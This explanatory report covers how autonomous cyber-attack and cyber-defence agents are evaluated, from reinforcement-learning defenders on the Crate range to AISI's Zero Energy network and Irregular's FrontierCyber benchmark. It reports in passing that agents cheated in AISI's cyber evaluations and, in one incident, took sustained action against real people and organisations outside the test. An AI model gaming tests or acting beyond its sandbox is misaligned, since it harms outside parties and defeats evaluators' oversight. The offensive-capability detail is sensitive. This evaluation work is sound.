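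Nyberg and colleagues compared two trained agents, one of them trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed alerts. They also tested a fixed rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing security logs. The people had the same two commands and always worked with simulated users present. Average costs were as follows (lower is better).

| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, users | Exploratory attacker, no users | Exploratory attacker, users |
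|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

The agent trained on imperfect alerts beat the fixed rule in all four conditions. This supports Nyberg and colleagues' conclusion that a trained agent can outperform a hand-written rule on real software. But the agent trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule every time, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to beat it.

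Against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat both trained agents, with or without users. Adding users raised the better agent's costs by about 80% and roughly doubled those of the other agent and the fixed rule. The attack and defence costs with users present show that most of the increase came from the defenders' responses to false alerts.

| Defender, against the guided attacker with users | Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Total |
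|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The trained agents limited the attacker's damage better than people did, but they caused far more disruption. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily an organisation weighs each kind of loss. On these averages, it would have to weigh damage from the attack about 3.4 times as heavily as disruption before the better agent became preferable to doing nothing.

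When nobody stopped it, the exploratory attacker did much more damage, so a defence was worth more. With users present, the better agent's average cost was 21% lower than that of doing nothing, and without them it was 29% lower. But its results varied enormously, and each combination of agent, attacker and user condition had only about seven or eight episodes, so the advantage in either condition could be due to chance. Users made less difference with this attacker, raising the defenders' costs by 5% to 14%, probably because its scanning already set off many alerts on the office machines.

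People had the lowest costs overall, largely because they were better at ignoring false alerts. They did about three times as well as the better agent against the exploratory attacker, but their average against the guided attacker was slightly worse than doing nothing, and only one of the three people who faced it beat that baseline. Five people are too few to estimate human performance precisely, but the difference against the exploratory attacker is large enough to take seriously.

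Nyberg and colleagues also varied the network by removing up to three of its 37 machines at random before an episode. This made no significant difference to any agent, and the choice of attacker affected the results most. But removing so few machines is a weak test of generalisation to new networks. None of the three removable machines was on the guided attacker's list of targets, and the agents had also trained on simulated networks with varying layouts.

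### Faults that only the range exposed

For several rounds, Lore malfunctioned and hardly attacked. Nyberg and colleagues were running only the trained agents and the fixed rule, and they assumed that these defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of the do-nothing defender, which also did very well. After that, they started each day by running the attacker without a defender to check that it worked. A study that compared only trained agents could have reported these rounds as a success.

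Other problems came from differences between the simulator and the range. The defender treated every command as successful, but some failed because a message queue was full. An early version let the defender delete user accounts, until the researchers found that deleting the administrator account the attacker had taken over broke the machine. At first, the simulated users also undid the defender's work by restarting computers it had shut down.

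Some faults lasted for the whole evaluation. The machine where the attacker started mistakenly had no monitoring software, so the defender couldn't see or remove the attacker there. In the simulator, the defender could block the attacker completely. Alerts about attempts to connect to other subnets also never reached the defender. These faults may have made the trained agents look worse than they would on a correctly configured network. But real networks also have unmonitored machines and missing alerts, so a useful defender has to cope with them.

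### What counts in favour of simulators

These agents had to be trained in a simulator because the range was too slow. A simulator also lets researchers change the attacker, starting point and layout in every episode, and train an attacker to find a defender's weaknesses.

As with the robot simulators, the comparison between defenders carried over from the simulator to the range, even though the simulator was a very simplified model of the network. In their earlier simulated experiments, Nyberg and colleagues found that the fixed rule did best with perfect alerts and a trained agent did best with noisy ones. Alerts on the range were noisy, and the agent trained on imperfect alerts again beat the rule.

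Simple changes to a simulator can greatly improve an agent's performance on real software. Adding false and missed alerts during training cut the agent's costs on the range by between 37% and 56%, depending on the attacker and whether users were present. The training used a false-alert rate of 1% for each type of attack step, while Nyberg and colleagues measured an average of 1.7% on the range without users and 3.3% with them. Training with more realistic rates might reduce the costs further, but they didn't test this.

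Developers can also check a simulator against real software while they build it. Hicks and colleagues recommend NASimEmu as an example. Its simulator and emulator share an interface, so researchers can run an attack in both and compare the results. As a next step, Nyberg and colleagues suggest training an agent in the simulator and then continuing with a smaller amount of experience from the real network.

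*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which agents' policies transferred successfully from simulation to emulation, with success rates as low as 66%. A 66% success rate could be very useful to an attacker, but failing one time in three could be disastrous for a defender.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) made transfer an explicit aim of its research programme on autonomous cyber defence. The programme developed a series of increasingly realistic environments, from Yawning Titan to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Its researchers trained an agent in PrimAITE, a simulator of intermediate detail, and tried to transfer it to PalisAIDE. According to Hicks and colleagues, Short reported in a 2025 paper that the transfer had some success, but only after considerable engineering work to deal with differences between the two environments. Hicks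 and colleagues give no success rate, so it is unclear how much of its simulated performance the agent kept.

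## Cyber ranges for language-model agents

Simulators such as CybORG give an agent a fixed list of actions. A language-model agent types commands and reads the replies, so it can try things that no simulator has rules for. Testers therefore need real software for it to attack. At first they mostly used capture-the-flag tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests advanced models before their release, has since put much of its effort into cyber ranges, where an agent must move through a whole network.

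### Why capture-the-flag tasks were not enough

Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI often has only a short time with a new model, and that automatic scoring makes capture-the-flag tasks quick to mark. Public tasks also come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may already have tried them. But their solutions are public too, so AISI commissioned private tasks and began having people attempt them for comparison.

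Checking for a string shows only whether the agent finished, so an agent that completes most of an attack scores zero, the same as one that never starts. Testers can divide a task into checkpoints and give credit for each, or use software to search the records for where agents get stuck, which helps when there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

Other weaknesses come from the way people build these tasks. Most use only Linux servers, while company networks also have Windows machines and sometimes specialised systems that run industrial equipment. The test network usually has just a few machines, and each can reach all the others, so the agent can quickly find every target. False leads are rare. Real attacks involve a lot of tedious exploration, which competition organisers leave out because players would find it boring. Ghanem considers this exploration very valuable to test, since it is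 probably one of the areas where the difference between people and models matters most.

Capture-the-flag tasks also rarely include good monitoring. Ghanem said an agent's ability to avoid detection is probably the first thing he would want to check. A tester could add monitoring, a few false leads or a Windows machine to an existing task, but AISI decided it was better to build new networks that resembled the ones it was worried about.

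### How AISI designs a range

AISI wanted each range to have several operating systems, firewalls between sections, and monitoring like a real company's. It also wanted to spread useful information around the network. A document on one machine might describe a distant section, so the agent would have to remember it, change its plan and return to something it had passed earlier.

This last aim is hard to combine with procedural generation. Some tools assemble ranges automatically from a stock of vulnerabilities, but Ghanem said it is very hard to get a coherent story across the network unless somebody designs it as a whole. A tester who designs networks by hand may have only two or three, whereas CoinRun's generator can produce billions of levels with almost no extra work.

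The technology used to run a cyber range also affects its realism. Capture-the-flag tasks usually run in containers, which package a program with the files it needs but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but Linux containers can't run Windows. AISI considered keeping containers and adding software firewalls between them, but rejected this because it would still have been difficult to run other operating systems and monitor the network realistically.

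AISI instead uses virtual machines, each with its own complete operating system, on powerful physical servers. This lets it arrange the network almost however it likes and run outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely. Virtual machines use more computing power and take longer to reset than containers, which matters when a test needs many runs.

Cyber ranges existed long before language-model agents, but AISI found none that suited its purpose. Companies had built some for the reinforcement-learning agents and scripted tools of the early 2020s. Most others were for training people, and often limited the player's choices in order to teach a particular vulnerability. Ghanem thinks few people build better ones because those with the right skills are busy defending real networks. For the same reason, companies rarely keep good test copies of their own networks.

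SpecterOps, a US security company, helped design and build the ranges for AISI's first large published study of this kind. The company's page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for this work.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

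In both ranges, the builders planted a chain of vulnerabilities, so that each step gives the attacker what it needs for the next. They therefore know the attack is possible and can measure partial progress by counting steps. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure how well it could break in from outside. Ghanem said that AISI assumed this access because attackers have many ways of getting it, and because AISI was more interested in what an agent could do afterwards.

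With a budget of 10 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%), so the step count made the agent look closer to finishing than it was. On Cooling Tower, no run completed more than three of the seven steps.

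A month later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, and in May a newer version of the model completed both ranges. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the success rates.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Seven models | None; best run 22 of 32 steps | None; best run 3 of 7 steps |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs | None |
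| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

The change from no complete runs to several is clear, but the apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos on The Last Ones could easily be luck. With ten runs each, the 95% interval for the completion rate is 7% to 65% for the older version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, are somewhat better evidence that it had improved.

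Progress was also rapid outside the two ranges, on a separate set of narrower security tasks that AISI uses to measure time horizons. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In its May update, AISI said recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

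The estimates of human time are less certain. AISI estimated in the March paper that an expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, and in its April report on Mythos that it would take 20. The successes don't depend on this estimate, but any claim about how much human work the agent did is only approximate.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest it has reported on, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal.

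Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the technical report. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run automated security software. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture.

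The agent started on a machine that could connect to the network, but it had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI told it nothing else about how to proceed.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, released between July and November 2026, and two of them solved it in every run they completed.

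| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful runs | No successful runs |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

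All 23 successful runs probably cost around $7,000 in model usage, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of specialist work. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would take about 185 hours if AISI did them one after another. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that AISI tested the model between 10 and 13 November, so AISI must have run several copies of the range at once.

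The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems and designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned in different parts of the network, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI takes this behaviour as a sign that the models may be better at solving unfamiliar problems on their own.

### What an unplanted path changes

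When evaluators plant a route to the goal, an agent can succeed by finding it. The agent can also benefit from assuming that a solution exists, and may recognise the kinds of weakness that test builders like to use. Zero Energy's builders had not prepared a solution. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's review of the design found no complete route to the goal. The two Astra models therefore found something that experienced people had missed, which is much closer to what a real attacker has to do.

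The range was also new and private when AISI first ran models on it, so the models can't have learned how to get through it from published solutions, though their training surely included a great deal about the software it uses. Zero Energy is therefore a much better test of generalisation than an old public capture-the-flag task.

Without a set attack path, nobody knows beforehand whether the test is possible. If AISI had run only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures could have meant either that the model was too weak or that the network had no exploitable flaw. The failures became informative only when other models succeeded. It is also harder to tell how close a failed agent came, because there are no listed steps to count.

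Marking also needs more care when there is no planted path. Evaluators can't compare the agent's actions with an intended route, so someone has to read the record to decide whether an unexpected success came from attacking the network or from exploiting a fault in the test. This is a practical concern because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

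GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which puts its true success rate there at 74% or more, by the calculation for a perfect record. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because they are equivalent to 12 attempts at one CoinRun level. If AISI built ten equally varied networks and the agent solved each of them, the same calculation would support a success rate of at least 69% on networks of that kind. At five months per network, one team would need more than four years to build all ten.

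A single range can also make progress look more sudden than it is. The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of complete attack workflows. The average success rate there rose from 27% to 59%, a large but less abrupt improvement. A model may need to get only slightly better at a few critical skills for its score on one difficult network to go from 0% to 100%.

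### What made Zero Energy easier than it should have been

The range's most important omission was a security team. Its machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. An agent could make easily detected mistakes for hours and still continue, so the successes are no evidence that either model could avoid being caught.

AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive parts of a computer, including stored login secrets. These protections didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, which AISI used to put realistic Windows systems on its ranges. Turning the protections off made those systems less realistic in one respect. The systems' software updates also dated from before September 2026, so they were missing at least two months of security fixes when AISI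 tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first taking over a machine on the outer part of the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that this unintentionally put the models in "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details.

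Because of the error, the results can't show whether the models would have completed the first stage as AISI designed it. The rest of the attack is still meaningful, because the models had to get from inside the network to control of the research section, and Ghanem's ranges deliberately started inside the network. The error also doesn't easily explain why the two Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, since Sol presumably had the same advantage.

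Another reason not to dismiss the result is that real companies also make configuration mistakes that their reviewers miss, as AISI's checks missed the router fault. A defender would want to know whether an agent can find and use such mistakes. But AISI can't yet tell how much of the result came from this fault and how much from the models' ability to defeat the protections that worked as intended. It plans to correct the fault, strengthen the separation between sections of the network, and test agents from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

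### What may have held the models back

Other conditions probably made the models look less capable than they are. AISI said that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run already used 73.1 million tokens, and AISI's earlier work found that models complete more of an attack when they have more tokens. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI thinks even GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

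The models had no internet access, whereas a real attacker could look up documentation, download tools and read about recently discovered vulnerabilities. AISI used to provide internet access in some tests for this reason. It changed its approach after an incident it reported in August 2026, in which agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test.

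AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of its tests and reconsidered their design. The institute resumed most evaluation activity around the beginning of October. A range keeps the agent away from real systems only if its outbound connections are secure, but closing those connections also removes tools that an attacker would have.

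Zero Energy differed from a real company in some ways that could help or hinder an attacker. The range was small, which left less to search. But a large company usually has old machines, forgotten accounts and exceptions to its rules, any of which might offer an easier route than a carefully built test network. Zero Energy had no real users, so there was nobody to deceive and no ordinary activity to hide among. It also had no cloud services, which AISI says most organisations depend on. This test does not show whether the models would do better or worse on a network with cloud services.

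Disabling the safeguards has no clear effect on how difficult the network is. OpenAI adds safeguards to its public models to stop people using the models for attacks, and AISI had them switched off to measure the underlying ability. The success rates therefore don't apply to people using the public version, who would first have to get past the safeguards.

### A floor for the models and a warning about real networks

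AISI calls its findings a floor for what the two models can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the models' novel behaviour suggests abilities beyond those it has reported. The perfect scores also support treating the findings as a floor, because a range that a model solves in every completed run can't show the limit of that model's ability.

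In a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), NCSC deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh told all organisations that progress in AI has changed their risks. He also cautioned that the test results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

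These statements are compatible because AISI's floor is about the models and Haigh's warning is about organisations. GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least what it did on Zero Energy under the conditions of that test, but its success rate could be much lower on a network with working protections, cloud services and people watching for intruders. The word "floor" would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the model would succeed at least as often against real companies.

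Haigh still considered the danger serious, and noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports his view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some proportion of UK company networks by themselves, particularly those that don't meet government security standards. He based this judgement partly on the NCSC's experience of how companies protect themselves. AISI's test alone couldn't establish that proportion, because AISI didn't choose its network to represent British companies.

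The result is strong evidence that an AI agent can attack a network even when nobody has left it an obvious path. It is weaker evidence about how often such an attack would succeed. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware, even GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges.

### Adding defenders who respond

Haigh expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. The fastest run took more than five hours, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took more than fifteen. Defenders may have less time than that to respond, because an agent spends part of a run reasoning or working on its own machine, where they can't see it, and the first clear alert might come near the end. To estimate how much time they would have to spare, evaluators would need to know when the first useful alert appeared and how long a team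 would take to act on it.

AISI said in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added some of the tooling. Ghanem had called such defences incredibly important in early 2025, but progress was slow, partly because an active defender changes the network during a run, while a network without one can behave in much the same way every time.

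The simplest addition is an alert penalty, which deducts points or ends the run when monitoring software detects the agent. A program can apply the same rule to hundreds of runs, and a model that succeeds without setting off alerts will score better than one that sets them off. But a real security team ignores or misses some alerts, so an agent that sets one off hasn't necessarily been caught. On Crate, the Swedish range, defenders that reacted to every false alarm seriously disrupted their own network.

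Irregular instead tests evasion, network attacks and vulnerability research in a set of 22 short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, which is evidence of a broad range of skills. The result doesn't show how likely the model is to stay hidden throughout a long attack, because a challenge counts as solved after one success in several attempts, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

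How much a security team changes the outcome may depend on the attacker. In the experiments on Crate, experienced defenders cut the average loss from the exploratory attacker by about three quarters, but against the guided attacker the disruption the defenders caused cancelled out the benefit.

These results may not carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra, because the attacker on Crate had a fixed set of methods. A language-model agent might detect that a machine had disappeared from the network and try another route, or it might waste hours on a connection that the defenders had closed. If the defenders were also language-model agents, each result would depend on two models and two scaffolds.

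Human defenders would make the tests much more expensive. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for supervision, one person watching 12 runs of median length would cost about $11,000, more than five times as much as the model. A company's security team would cost more still, because it has several people and works in shifts. The same team also couldn't defend the range 12 times, because after the first attack it would know where to look. Evaluators would need new teams or new networks, and both are scarce.

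Evaluators could start more cheaply by running many attacks without defenders, recording every alert, and giving the recordings to security analysts who haven't seen the attacks. Each analyst could mark when they would have investigated and say what they would have done. Ghanem similarly suggested studying records of agents' attacks to learn how to detect them. The analysts' answers would show whether an attack was visible in time, but evaluators would still need some live trials to find out how the agent reacts to a defence and whether it can adapt.

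## Testing on real products and live networks

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company. Evaluators can also test an agent on a system that already exists, such as a phone, a database or a university network. They don't have to design weaknesses for it, because it already has some from years of ordinary development and use. But the system keeps changing, an agent can do real damage to it, and nobody knows how many flaws it has.

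### Three designs

Evaluators can put an isolated copy of a real product in a laboratory and give the agent a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. They can run the agent on an organisation's live network with the owner's permission. They can also give the agent some software and ask it to find unknown flaws, without specifying an attack.

| | Isolated copy of a real product | Authorised test on a working network | Open-ended search for unknown flaws |
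|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real software and defences, but usually no users or security staff | Real users, old machines and mistakes, though staff may know about the test | Real code, but often no complete system around it |
| Repeatability | Good until the software changes or its flaws become public | Poor, because the network changes and its owner fixes what testers find | Poor, because results depend on the target, tools, budget and luck |
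| Risk | Low while the isolation holds | High, since a mistake can interrupt work or expose private data | Low when the agent only reads code, higher when it tries out an attack |
| Scoring | A program can check whether the agent reached the goal | Experts rate each flaw without knowing how many everyone missed | Experts have to confirm each report and judge how serious it is |

Open-ended searches produce totals that are hard to compare. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, while earlier testing with Claude Opus found 22. Fourteen of the 22 were high-severity, but there are no published severity ratings for the 271. The two searches may also have had very different budgets, so the totals can't show how much better the newer model was.

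A flaw isn't necessarily useful to an attacker either. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the faulty code may never run in the product's usual configuration, or an attacker may have no way to reach it.

### How FrontierCyber works

By December 2025, Irregular's more realistic tests had begun to turn up real flaws, including three zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about. Finding them hadn't been the aim of the tests. At around the same time, the company started work on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses isolated copies of real products, and it released the design in June 2026. Each challenge works like this:

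1. Irregular chooses the environment, for example a physical phone with particular apps and settings. It has to fix these exactly, because one extra app can open or close a route for the attacker.
2. It sets an objective, such as copying a file from the phone's Downloads folder, and hides a value that the agent can obtain only by achieving it. The objective is the same for every model.
3. It fixes the starting configuration, which covers the agent's access, tools, information and budget. In the phone example, the agent might control one app that has no special permissions. Irregular doesn't tell it where to look, and in most challenges doesn't know of a solution.
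4. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts the difficulty and labels the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction takes into account the programming language, how closely other people have already examined the code, how often they have found flaws in it, how many steps an attack is likely to need and how strong the defences are.
5. It adds markers that reveal partial progress. A phone's browser, for instance, shouldn't be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions.
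6. After the run, a program checks for the hidden value. Experts study the record to see how the agent succeeded, or how far it got. A language model helps them, using standards based on examples that experts have graded.
7. Irregular saves the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules as a dated snapshot.

The challenges range from phones and routers to databases and image-processing libraries. In one, the agent has to build a web page that takes control of a program on any computer that opens it. In another, the agent can get into a phone only by sending it a text message.

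The fixed goal deals with Irregular's objection to open-ended searches, because a flaw earns full credit only if the agent can use it to achieve something. The markers also make failures more informative than they were on Zero Energy. But an agent that makes progress along a route nobody thought to mark may appear to have made none, unless an expert notices.

### Why two models need the same snapshot and date

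Two models tested on the same snapshot face the same tasks, but those tasks can become easier over time. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in July. An agent that attacked the product in June had to discover the flaw itself, while one that attacks the same version in September could look it up. Switching to the latest version in September wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the vendor may have fixed the flaw that the June agent used. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time.

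When a test uses real software, a difference of even a few hours in timing can matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which the model had to run code outside a restricted environment. In the project's source code, the model noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and the model worked out how to exploit it, reaching the goal about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the corrected version four days later. If the test had started an hour earlier, the model would have begun without that clue, and a week later the latest version would no longer have had the flaw.

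Changing the snapshot can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) in a later one that used a different snapshot. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the same 226 challenges (38%), which is about two and a half times Sol's success rate on that snapshot but nearly four times its rate in the first assessment.

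A newer model can have an advantage even when both models are run on the same day, because its training data is usually more recent and may describe flaws that became public after the older model's training ended. Testing on up-to-date software reduces this advantage, since vendors have usually fixed the flaws they have announced.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

Irregular published its comparison of the two models in September 2026.

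| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is too large to be due to chance. If the challenges are independent, the 23-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 31 points. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because an agent may be able to use one flaw to solve several challenges that involve the same product.

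The difficulty labels are less convincing. Success should fall as the labelled difficulty rises, but Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* likens the factors behind the labels to those a security engineer weighs by instinct. A product that looks difficult to an engineer may contain a flaw that a model finds easily. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and relies on results across the whole suite, but these averages suggest that the errors don't cancel out within each band. A score on the Hard challenges is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached a particular level of skill.

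The zero on Elite challenges is also weak evidence, because there were only seven of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A model that solves a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

The flaws Astra found include one in the latest release of a widely used open-source database. Astra turned it into a working exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent. The exploit let Astra run its own code on the database server. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them. Some challenges deliberately use old versions with known flaws, so not all 86 successes were new discoveries.

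### What evaluators mean by "hardened"

Irregular also reports that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This appears to contradict OpenAI, which says the same model broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a set of exploits that could take over a computer through its browser. The experts then found they had given it a version of the browser without some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

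Irregular's assessment doesn't define "fully hardened", and one of Astra's successes shows why the definition matters. Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser and ran its own code there, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past the sandbox. OpenAI reports that Astra's attack did get past the sandbox of the browser OpenAI tested.

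The working conditions also differed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could use the web and up to 64 assistant agents, whereas Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. AISI used "hardened" in another sense, to describe a whole company network. Help Net Security lists the Windows protections and recent updates that this network lacked.

The results are therefore compatible. One confirmed success shows that an attack is possible, despite Irregular's failures. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how often Astra would succeed, because it describes only two targets and gives no success rate over repeated attempts. OpenAI also withholds the products' names, so outsiders can't judge how well protected they were.

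The difference matters for policy as well as measurement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded from its combined evidence that Astra had reached this level, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. An evaluator with a stricter definition of "hardened" could have drawn a different conclusion from the same tests.

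### Agents and professionals on a university network

A live network can have forgotten servers and badly chosen passwords, which a laboratory copy of a browser lacks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the working computer-science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals did the same job for $2,000 each.

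Everyone started with a student's level of access. Lin and colleagues asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours. They also built a new scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to other models and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Experts rated how difficult each flaw was to detect ($D$) and to exploit ($E$), and added points for its severity ($W$), from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. A flaw that the participant exploited scored

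$$D + E + W$$

and one that the participant only confirmed scored

$$D - 0.2E + W$$

With invented ratings of 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation, a critical flaw would be worth 17 points if the participant exploited it and 11 otherwise. Some of the results:

| Participant | Flaws reported | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
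| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would still have come second on severity alone and third on technical difficulty alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on how the formula weighs the two. But Lin and colleagues ran each version only once, and they say their samples are too small for reliable statistical tests.

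Lin and colleagues emphasise that ARTEMIS can cost as little as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and came seventh of the 15 participants that found anything. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither price includes the cost of the people who watched the agents.

Testing only on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, would have missed the largest difference between scaffolds. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of those tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent with the same model. Lin and colleagues had expected a result like this because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a long job but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. One run with each scaffold isn't enough to measure the size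 of that advantage.

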